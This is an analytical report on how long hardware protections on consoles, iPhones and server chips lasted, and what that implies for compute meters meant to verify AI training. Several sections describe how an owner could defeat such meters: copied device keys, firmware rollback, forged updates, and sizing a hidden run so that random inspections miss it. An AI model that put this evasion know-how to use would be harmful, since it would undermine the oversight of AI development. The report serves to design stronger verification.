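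AMD made both the Xbox One's processor and the Epyc server processors, but the Epyc processors were much easier to glitch. The Berlin team's automated search produced its first successful glitch on a new Epyc processor in less than six hours. Microsoft had set out to improve on the security of its earlier consoles, and its engineer Tony Chen described the measures in a 2019 talk, according to Pure Xbox (2026). Console makers expect their customers to attack the hardware, and the maker of a compute meter would have to expect the same.

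But Xbox owners also had less reason to attack their consoles, because Microsoft offers a Developer Mode in which they can run their own apps, including emulators for older games. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* says that parts of the community therefore saw hacking the console as unnecessary. The maker of a compute meter could not offer a similar alternative, because the owner would want to do what the meter is supposed to prevent.

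Bliss requires changes to the console's circuit board and works only on the original 2013 model, so the table could also list the later Xbox models as unbroken.

### Two flaws and nine generations of iPhone chips

Protections in Apple's phones have lasted for both short and long periods. On 18 June 2026, the security company Paradigm Shift published a boot ROM flaw in the A12 and A13 chips, which Apple used in the iPhone XS and iPhone 11. *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) traces the flaw to an error in the chips' USB controller, combined with a memory protection that the boot ROM left in bypass mode. The company advises affected users to move to newer hardware.

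The previous public flaw of this kind, checkm8, appeared in 2019 and affected the chips from the A5 to the A11. Sims points out in *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* that the two flaws together affect every iPhone from the 4S to the 11, and that the newer attack requires physical access and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

The checkm8 exploit appeared 22 months after the iPhone X went on sale and almost eight years after the iPhone 4S did. The same discovery broke both phones, and the intervals differ only because the 4S came out much earlier. A short interval can therefore mean that a new product inherited an old flaw, not that it was unusually easy to attack.

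Newer protections made some difference. The A13 can detect certain kinds of tampering with memory, and Paradigm Shift needed a long series of extra steps to get around this. The A14 and later chips set the memory protection correctly, so the flaw cannot be used on them. Apple had closed the gap, deliberately or not, in a phone it began selling in 2020, more than five years before the flaw became public.

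MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) reports that the flaw does not directly affect the Secure Enclave, Apple's security coprocessor, but gives attackers more opportunities to attack it. If the table counted only direct breaks of the Secure Enclave, the iPhone XS and iPhone 11 would be listed as unbroken. But according to Sims, checkm8 later became a way to bypass the security chips in some Macs, so a boot ROM flaw can also expose a neighbouring coprocessor.

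### A constant-rate estimate

The simplest estimate assumes that every unbroken device faces the same chance of a public break each month. Let *d* be the number of breaks and *T* the total number of months for which all the devices were exposed. An unbroken device contributes its months to *T* but adds nothing to *d*. Then

*r* = *d* / *T*

median = ln 2 / *r*

where *r* is the monthly rate and the median is the age by which half the devices would be broken.

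Suppose five devices were broken after 27, 13, 26, 5 and 15 months. Their total exposure *T* is 86 months, so *r* is 5/86, or about 0.058 per month, and the estimated median is about 12 months. Including two more devices that are still unbroken after 100 months each raises *T* to 286 months and the estimated median to about 40, even though the data on the five broken devices are the same.

The real dates show the same effect. The last column below gives the chance of a public break within five years, which is 1 − e^(−60*r*).

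| Devices counted | Breaks | Months exposed | Median | Broken within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven processors from the previous sections | 7 | 181 | 18 months | 90% |
| All thirteen devices | 11 | 609 | 38 months | 66% |
| All thirteen, plus iPhone chips A15 to A19 | 11 | 774 | 49 months | 57% |
| Only the Xbox One, the Switch 2 and the four iPhones | 4 | 428 | 74 months | 43% |

The choice of devices skews both the 18-month and 74-month figures for how long protections lasted, and skeptics or sellers of compute meters could quote whichever suits them. The 18-month figure comes entirely from products that researchers broke, while the 74-month figure relies on the Xbox One, which is famous because it lasted so long. The figure for all thirteen devices is less skewed, but they are still not a random sample.

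Decisions about individual dates matter much less. Measuring the Switch's interval from the Shield TV's release would raise the median for the seven processors from 18 months to about 20. Including the mining limiter would lower it to about 16.

Even if the thirteen devices were a fair sample, eleven breaks would be too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the median time to a break runs from 21 to 77 months. The Kaplan–Meier method, which does not assume a constant rate, gives a median of 33 months.

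That assumption also fits the data poorly. Seven of the breaks came within 33 months, and the other four took at least 67. The devices may belong to two groups with very different break rates, in which case a median of 38 months describes neither group well.

A regulator could not rely on a manufacturer's earlier chips to predict how long a new accelerator's protections will last. One AMD processor was broken after 5 months and another after 148. The protections on Apple's iPhone X lasted 22 months, and those on its successor, the XS, lasted 93. Nvidia's ranged from 13 months for the chip in the Switch to 67 for the Tegra X2.

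### Shared flaws

The confidence interval depends on each break being a separate event, but one glitching attack broke both Rome and Milan, and one USB flaw broke both the iPhone XS and the iPhone 11. If each pair is counted as one device, starting from the first sale of the older one, there are nine breaks in 523 months.

This raises the median only slightly, to about 40 months. But it leaves less evidence, and the 95 percent interval widens to 21–88 months.

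The remaining nine are not fully independent either. Researchers reuse tools and apply what they learn from breaking one chip to the next. The Berlin team had studied AMD's coprocessor for years before it glitched Rome and Milan. If three generations of accelerators shared a boot ROM design, a regulator would have much less than three independent chances of finding a secure one.

### Breaks that stay private

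All the intervals in the table end at publication, so each is only an upper limit on how long the protection held.

Switchbrew's records show that about two years passed between the discovery and disclosure of a flaw in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Falcon processor. Four of the eleven intervals in the table are shorter than that. If researchers had kept those four breaks private for as long as the Falcon flaw, their public intervals would have more than doubled without any improvement in the products.

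Researchers sometimes have good reason to delay publishing a flaw, since publication encourages the vendor to fix it. In October 2026, a developer released a way to run unauthorised software on the Switch 2. Another console hacker, Gezine, congratulated him but thought it "too early to burn the exploit", as quoted in Comptoir Hardware's *Pour jailbreaker la Switch 2, il a sorti Codex* (2026).

A flaw can also go unpublished for much longer than two years. Researchers at the security company IOActive disclosed SinkClose in 2024. It lets an attacker who already has high privileges run code in a mode of AMD's main processors that the operating system cannot see. According to Bryant, the affected processors date back to 2006. The public record does not show whether anyone else used the flaw during those 18 years.

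Hardware security modules, separate devices that guard an organisation's most valuable keys, may have a similarly misleading record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an unnamed expert who said that security researchers had broken every such module they got hold of. This is one person's recollection, with no count of modules or attempts. If it is roughly right, some products look secure because few researchers can obtain one.

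### Who attacks, and why

The same problem applies to AI accelerators. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023. Millions of people own a games console or an iPhone, and a student can buy a used one to experiment on and possibly ruin, but few hobbyists can do the same with an H100.

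Nvidia has sold the H100 since 2022, and the security studies described earlier did not extract its device key. Adding it as another unbroken device would raise the median for the whole sample only slightly, to about 41 months. Doing so would also treat four years in which few outsiders could examine the chip as equal to four years of attacks on a popular console.

A compute meter would change who wants to break the chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the power of large AI models could give some actors a strong incentive to evade such mechanisms, and conclude that the hardware must withstand skilled attackers with ample resources. Console hackers mostly work in their spare time, whereas a large AI developer could pay a full-time team and supply all the chips it needed.

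Protections on an accelerator could last longer than those on consoles did, because far more people attack consoles. They could also fail sooner, because a company with billions of dollars at stake could put more effort into a single attack than the hobbyists did. The second effect probably matters more if the owner is determined, since one well-funded team is enough to break the protections.

### Vendors' vulnerability counts

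Vendors also publish figures on their own security. Bryant reports that Intel mitigated 21 hardware vulnerabilities in 2024, all found by its own researchers. Across new Intel products released since early 2023, he counts one hardware flaw found by outsiders that required a change, and that change was an update to an existing mitigation. Over the same period, he says, AMD disclosed ten hardware flaws that outsiders had found in its newest platforms.

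These figures come from an interested party and leave out flaws that AMD found internally, so they do not show which company's chips had more flaws. A low count of flaws found by outsiders may mean a better product, but it may also mean that fewer of them examined it or that the vendor classed their findings as firmware flaws.

An external count like this can also miss attacks that a determined owner could use but the vendor treats as out of scope, such as TEE.fail.

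The severity scores that Bryant quotes are also a poor guide to how much these flaws matter for metering. StackWarp scores 3.2 out of 10, which counts as low, and EntrySign scores 6.4. Scores are lower when an attacker needs special privileges, but the hardware's owner already has them.

A count also doesn't measure time. Estimating a rate would require the vendor to publish when each affected chip went on sale, when someone first reported each flaw, and which chips had survived serious testing. The 21 internal discoveries do show that a vendor that searches carefully still finds hardware flaws.

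### Whether AI shortens the interval

Most of the breaks in the table came before AI agents could do much of this work. The clearest newer case is Sammy Hajhamid's October 2026 attack on the Switch 2, for which he used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The hacker connected two consoles to devices that let software see the screen and send commands, and a remotely operated switch pressed the power button whenever a console froze. Codex first tried the console's web browser but did not fully succeed. It then found an arithmetic error in SmileBASIC 4, a $25 programming application. Infobae's *Un hacker desbloqueó la Nintendo Switch 2 por primera vez* (2026) reports that the whole job took about two weeks.

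Comptoir Hardware and mobiFlip's *Nintendo Switch 2* both report that this attack does not give access to the kernel and has to be run again after every restart, although Infobae calls it the first complete software hack of the console. The attack also does not reach the boot ROM. The table therefore still lists the Switch 2 as unbroken.

The attack came 16 months after the console's release. Researchers without such tools had presented attacks on the original Switch 9 months after its release, so the time to an attack did not shrink, but the amount of work may have. hexkyz and SciresM spent an estimated 300 to 400 hours on the original console's security coprocessor, although that was a much harder target than an application.

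Barr (2026) argues in the trade press article *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* that people with little skill are using AI tools to undermine the idea of locked-down consoles, but he gives no measurements. He also reports that attempts to jailbreak the PlayStation 5 intensified after Sony announced plans to stop making discs for new games by 2028. Some of the recent activity may come from angrier customers rather than better tools.

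The three longest intervals in the table, those of the Xbox One, iPhone XS and iPhone 11, all ended between March and June 2026. This is only weak evidence that breaks are accelerating in general, because the three breaks came from just two discoveries, and the Xbox One break is credited in the coverage to Gaasedelen's purpose-built measuring tools.

Under the constant-rate model, if AI doubled the monthly rate, the median for all thirteen devices would fall from 38 months to 19. Nobody has measured AI's actual effect on the rate, which probably differs by type of attack. Software can search firmware as fast as computing power allows, while voltage glitching requires restarting a physical chip for every attempt. However, Hajhamid's equipment shows that an AI agent can run repeated experiments on real hardware.

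Defenders can use the same tools. The maintainers of the open-source projects that MacDonald and colleagues searched can now fix the flaws the agents found. Vendors also have source code and design documents that outsiders may need months to reconstruct. Baker and colleagues list such adversarial testing among the work still needed before states could rely on verification built into chips.

A vendor can correct a boot ROM only before manufacture, but it can still repair software later. *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026) reports that Nintendo removed SmileBASIC 4 from its shop within days and that an update had apparently closed the flaw by 10 November. Comptoir Hardware notes that removing the application from the shop did not disable copies already installed.

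Protections on accelerators already in use will therefore probably not last as long as past ones did. Their makers finalized the boot ROMs before these tools were available, and attackers can keep applying new tools to code that can't be changed. It is less certain whether protections on chips still in design will also fail sooner, because a vendor that searches thoroughly before manufacture could remove many of the flaws attackers would otherwise find.

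## What the breaks would do to a compute meter

A compromised compute meter would usually keep sending records with valid signatures, so a verifier with no other evidence would miss most of the false ones. After learning of the break, the verifier would also have to decide which existing records to stop trusting.

### Which failures a verifier could notice

If unauthorized code on the coprocessor halves the count, the record still contains the correct identity, firmware version and sequence number. To detect the false count, the verifier needs a measurement from outside the chip, such as the building's electricity use.

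With a copied device key, the owner can sign an accelerator's records on an ordinary computer while the accelerator runs unrecorded. If both sent records, the verifier would find two different records with the same sequence number, so a careful owner lets only the computer report. A register of accelerators does not help, because the copied identity is already on it. Petrie describes a related trick in which thousands of chips can share a licence meant for one if owners can change a chip's identity.

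An owner who restores old firmware may leave more for the verifier to notice. If the old release has no meter, the owner can run the chip unrecorded for a month and then reinstall the current release. The verifier will see a month without records, but the owner can say the chip was switched off. If the old release has a meter with a known flaw, the owner can send false counts, but the verifier can tell which release signed them if the signing key depends on the firmware version.

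An update forged with a stolen firmware signing key is easiest to notice if the chip derives its device key from a hash of the firmware, because the verifier would not recognise the resulting key. AMD derives the key from the firmware's version number instead, so the forged update would look to the verifier like the latest release.

### Records that lose their value afterwards

Once a break is public, the verifier has to work out when the owner could first have used it.

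| Failure | Records in doubt | What could save some of them |
|---|---|---|
| False counts from foreign code | All records from that design since the flaw first shipped | Outside measurements from the same period |
| Copied device key | That chip's records since the owner first had it, or every chip's if the method works on the whole design | Outside measurements from the same period |
| Restored old firmware | Records signed under the flawed version, and any gaps | Keys that depend on the version, if the root secret is safe |
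| Forged update | Records from every chip that accepts the stolen key, since the earliest possible date of the theft | Keys that depend on a hash of the firmware |

It is hard to establish when a break was first used, because people who use one privately don't announce it. Suppose researchers published a class break 38 months after an accelerator's first sale, the median for the thirteen devices compared earlier. An owner who had run 10,000 of these accelerators from the start would have filed 380,000 monthly records, and the verifier could no longer rely on the signature on any record.

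Frequent reporting is an easy way to limit backdating. Someone who steals a device key today can sign a record dated last year, but they cannot change a record that the verifier already holds. If the owner has to report every day, and each record includes fresh random data from the verifier, the owner cannot rewrite the year's figures in December. The daily figures may still have been false when the owner sent them.

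A verifier can also rebuild some evidence without the meter. Baker and colleagues describe rerunning random segments of a declared training run on trusted chips to check whether they approximately reproduce the claimed results. If the developer had kept intermediate copies of the model, this could confirm declared work long after the meter's records had become worthless. The method needs further tests, because a developer might be able to fake results it never computed. It also cannot reveal an undeclared run, which is what an owner would falsify a meter to hide.

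### A case of 10,000 accelerators

Suppose a company owns 10,000 metered accelerators and wants to hide a training run. At $30,000 per H100, the price Baker and colleagues use, the chips cost $300 million.

If the break works through software, a few people can develop or buy the method and then install altered firmware over the data centre's management network. Shen and Qin installed altered firmware on AMD servers in much this way. Installing it on 10,000 chips takes little more work than installing it on ten.

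Now suppose each chip needs three hours of physical work, the most the Berlin researchers needed to attack the firmware TPM in a new PC. All 10,000 chips would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 person-years, so 30 technicians could finish in six months. At $100 an hour, the labour would cost $3 million, or 1 percent of the price of the chips. If the work extracts a device key, the company has to do it only once per chip, unless the verifier revokes the key.

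Keeping 30 technicians quiet would probably be harder than paying them. But the company has to falsify only as many meters as the hidden run needs. Take a run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. If each accelerator does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100, then

chips needed = 10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × seconds available)

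The last column below shows how many randomly chosen chips an inspector would have to examine for a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one. It assumes that the inspector always recognises an altered chip.

| Length of the hidden run | Chips with false records | Physical work | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9,600 | 28,800 hours | 1 |
| 90 days | 3,200 | 9,600 hours | 8 |
| One year | 800 | 2,400 hours | 36 |

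A company willing to wait a year would need little more than one person-year of physical work, which two or three trusted employees could do. Competitors may have better models by then, but the need for physical work still protects much better against a fast run than against a slow one, and the figure of 15 person-years overstates the obstacle.

### What an inspection would catch

Examining 36 chips is a modest task if altered chips look different from the others. Let *f* be the share of chips that the company has altered, *q* the chance that an inspector recognises an altered chip, and *n* the number inspected. The chance of missing them all is about

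(1 − *qf*)ⁿ

If inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips, the year-long run requires 74 inspections instead of 36. If they recognise none, no sample is large enough. The value of *q* depends on the attack:

- An add-on board that glitches the chip at every start has to stay in the machine, so an inspector who opens it should find the board.
- A key extracted on a workbench may leave nothing behind. The inspector would need a seal on each accelerator, fitted before the owner received it.
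- An attack that burns fuses, like Shen and Qin's, leaves a permanent change, but the inspector needs a way to read the fuses that the owner cannot falsify.
- Altered firmware can disappear before an announced visit. A surprise inspector who reads the flash memory directly might find it.

Inspectors could also run a task of known size and check that the meter counts it correctly. Altered firmware could pass by counting correctly only during the test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits only when they were being tested.

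Random inspection is therefore a good defence against attacks that need hardware to stay in place, but a poor one against software attacks, where the verifier depends mainly on measurements that do not come from the chip.

### Adding devices outside the chip

Baker and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the security record, which they call "mixed at best". They note that individual researchers with small budgets have defeated leading companies' protections, and that chip makers rarely pay outside laboratories to attack their products. They also say chip designers have a conflict of interest, since security can reduce performance or delay a release. A verifier may also distrust the factory, particularly if one side in a US–Chinese agreement makes the chips.

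They would still use security features inside the chip, because only these can show directly what code and data it processed. Outside the chip, they would add network taps to record a random sample of the data passing between chips, and analog sensors to measure things like power use and temperature. The verifier would then look for signs of undeclared work, such as a declared task that took longer or used more power than it should have. Interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence would provide further evidence and need little new technology.

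The earlier cases support the argument for separate devices. Intel's Node Manager sends its power readings through the Management Engine, and the Switch's TSEC accepted false readings from the hardware around it. A power sensor with its own keys, from another manufacturer, would have had neither weakness.

A tap or sensor outside the accelerator is also a small computer in the owner's building, and someone could break it in the same ways, as researchers reportedly have with hardware security modules. But outside devices can be simple, both parties can examine the design, and inspectors can take apart a random sample without destroying an expensive accelerator. A broken one is also much cheaper to replace.

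But they give less precise evidence. If power measurements have a 10 percent margin of error, the company in the example could hide the work of 1,000 chips, more than the year-long run needs. The true margin is unknown. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring wrongly identifies other work as AI training.

### Tamper evidence and the price of cheating

Ansari thinks a chip's protection should make cheating cost more than compliance for companies and other non-state groups, and should ensure that an attack by a state leaves evidence, as nuclear inspections do. He thinks requiring the chip to be tamper-proof sets the wrong standard.

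This goal is more achievable than perfect security. It can work because, as the inspection figures show, an inspector is more likely to find an attacked chip when the attack covers thousands of them.

The earlier breaks fit his tiers less well, because he expects companies to rely mainly on firmware flaws. A large AI developer could easily afford the Berlin team's $42 glitching equipment or the hardware for TEE.fail. The risk of exposure might deter it, and that risk depends on how good the inspections are and how many employees are involved.

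His cost test is also hard to meet. In the example, physical work on all 10,000 chips costs $3 million. If compliance meant giving up even a tenth of the use of $300 million worth of hardware, cheating would be much cheaper. A regulator's penalties, such as fines or lost access to new chips, would have to make up the difference after being multiplied by the chance of detection.

### Licences, sealed enclosures and redundant blocks

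Petrie's firmware design uses the meter to limit a chip's computation rather than to report it. A regulator signs a licence for a fixed number of clock cycles on one chip, which counts them down and stops when they run out. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The regulator can then use the licences issued to calculate the most computation a chip should have done, without relying on a report from the chip.

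Petrie estimated in 2024 that a robust version of this approach might take six months to develop and could reach existing accelerators as an update. He thought it simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter because it does not have to recognise the type of work. But unauthorised code on the coprocessor could ignore the limit altogether. Petrie accepts that physical attacks would work against this version, but suggests that they might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. The $42 attack on AMD's processors casts doubt on the need for expensive equipment. The difficulty of repeating an attack would still offer some protection, though less against an owner who needs only 800 chips.

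A later design by Petrie and co-authors, which Ansari describes under the name FlexHEG, puts the accelerator behind a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure. The processor monitors everything that passes in or out. If someone opens the enclosure, the processor wipes its secrets and can permanently disable the chip. This should make glitching and memory interposer attacks much harder, since both require access to the hardware inside.

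The enclosure would not stop an attack through commands the guarantee processor must accept. Its designers recommend basing that processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra, and MacDonald and colleagues' AI agents found previously unknown flaws in both. Open designs at least let outsiders find such flaws before manufacture. The designers expect strong physical security to take several years. O'Gara and colleagues still list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

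*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the accelerator. Each block switches off an essential circuit unless it receives a fresh licence from the regulator. Each licence works only for a random number generated by the block, so the owner cannot reuse it. The blocks need only a public key, so they hold no secret for an owner to extract. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors.

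One successful glitch gave researchers control of the coprocessors in AMD's server chips and the Tegra X2. With Petrie's blocks, an attacker would have to defeat thousands of separate circuits on every chip. He designed them for a case like the 10,000-chip example, in which a secret project with $1 billion tries to unlock a large fleet.

Thousands of copies of one circuit also share any design error, so a logical flaw could defeat them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, including some without cryptography. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against glitching and power analysis.

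Because the public key is fixed, the chip cannot switch to a new one if someone steals the regulator's private key. The thief can then issue licences for as long as the chip works. Petrie proposes limiting the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to approve each licence.

### Whether chip security has improved

Baker and colleagues acknowledge evidence against their pessimism. They quote Aarne and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that people could jailbreak an iPhone with publicly known methods only if its owner had not updated it for several years. Jailbreaks had been common in the early 2010s.

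The improvement is real, but the example is less useful for metering because an owner who wants to cheat can leave a chip without updates for years. Boot ROM flaws, such as the one in the iPhone XS and 11, remain whether or not the chip is updated. The iPhone 12, which that flaw does not affect, and the original Xbox One are better evidence for Aarne and colleagues' view.

These products show that a manufacturer can do much better than the sample average, but not that accelerator makers have done so. Nvidia sells mainly to customers who want protection from outsiders, and Baker and colleagues note that the company says it has no bug bounty programme to pay people who report flaws.

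### The cost of replacing the chips

If a flaw is in the silicon, the only complete repair may be new chips. Baker and colleagues illustrate the cost with 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, which comes to $120 billion. The 4 million figure comes from an estimate of all the data-centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023, not only H100s.

The calculation gives a sense of scale but probably overstates the loss from a break, because owners replace accelerators anyway. If they normally keep one for five years and its value falls evenly, a break after three years destroys the remaining two-fifths of the purchase price, or $48 billion for the same 4 million chips. The company with 10,000 chips would lose $120 million instead of $300 million. However, the estimate could be too low for a break today, because Nvidia has sold many more accelerators since 2023.

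Regulators would be reluctant to impose even the smaller loss, especially on owners who had done nothing wrong. They would more likely leave the chips running and rely on other evidence. This reluctance is a strong argument for putting at least part of the meter in a separate device. If a replacement device cost $1,000 per accelerator, for illustration, replacing 4 million devices would cost $4 billion.

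### What follows for the design of a meter

**Trust in a design should expire.** Under the constant-rate estimate for the thirteen devices, the chance of a public break reaches 10 percent about 6 months after first sale and 25 percent after about 16 months. The verifier should count from the first sale of the design, not the purchase of each chip, because a class break also works on new chips of that design. A verifier could require more outside evidence as a design ages, since accelerators stay in use for years and rejecting every design after six months would be impractical.

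**The verifier should be able to replace every key that matters**, including the firmware signing key and the device keys. Separate signing keys for each batch of chips would limit the effect of one theft, unless the vendor stored them all in the same place. Baker and colleagues suggest that key revocation could transfer the vendor's power to approve firmware to the verifier, which would also reduce the danger from a bribed or coerced vendor. But a mechanism for changing keys gives attackers another target, which is one reason Petrie prefers to fix the public key in the circuit.

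**Rollback protection should be on when the chip leaves the factory.** Intel left this to computer makers on some chips, and others lacked the hardware for it. Petrie would have the chip report its version counter in its attestation, so the regulator can check that the owner has raised it. The regulator could then refuse new licences to chips that still accept flawed firmware. Owners could no longer go back to an earlier release when an update causes problems, so the vendor would have to test updates more carefully.

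**A meter and its cross-checks should fail independently.** The thirteen devices suggest a 66 percent chance of a public break within five years. If a meter and an outside sensor each had that chance, and the breaks were independent, the chance of both being broken would be 0.66², or about 44 percent. With a third independent device, the chance of all three being broken would be about 29 percent. Real devices would share some suppliers, software and attackers, so the benefit would be smaller.

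Someone also has to act when the readings disagree. Petrie would have the chip discard the rest of its licence after a failed consistency check. That is a strong deterrent, but a faulty sensor could stop an honest owner's work.

### Law and products in December 2026

No accelerator on sale in early December 2026 appears to include a governance meter. Ansari wrote in April that nobody had made either Petrie's security blocks or the sealed enclosure, and the main developments since then concern chip location.

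On 30 November Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the US would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track the location of processors for US government audits, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

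The software can help a regulator find a smuggled chip, but the regulator cannot tell from a chip's location how much work it has done. If the software runs under the customer's operating system, the customer may also be able to interfere with it. A change of driver was enough to undo Nvidia's mining limiter.

A chip can prove its location more directly by signing a reply to a message from a nearby server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term. But an owner who had copied the device key could put the copy on a computer at the approved address and move the accelerator elsewhere. Location checks therefore depend on the same keys as a meter.

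The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, had not become law by 4 December 2026. A House committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland reports, citing unnamed sources, that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed has agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress still has to pass. The Trump administration had not endorsed the Act by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

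The bill's requirements have varied. Eastland says the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the House committee's version was looser and did not require companies to build in tracking or a remote off-switch. It also accepted some of their existing security practices. Its backers still presented it as a location-verification law, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* shows.

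The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that built-in location checks could compromise the systems that use them. The same concern applies to a meter, which adds code and commands to a coprocessor that also protects the customer's secrets. That is a reason to keep the meter small and invite outsiders to attack it before manufacture.

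The provision closest to metering is in the Senate bill, apparently in its original version. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* describes a one-year government study of further protections, including tamper prevention and "workload verification" (checks on what a chip is computing). The Commerce Department could then require some of these protections within two years of the study. If the bill kept those terms and became law at the end of 2026, chip makers might have until the end of 2029 to comply.
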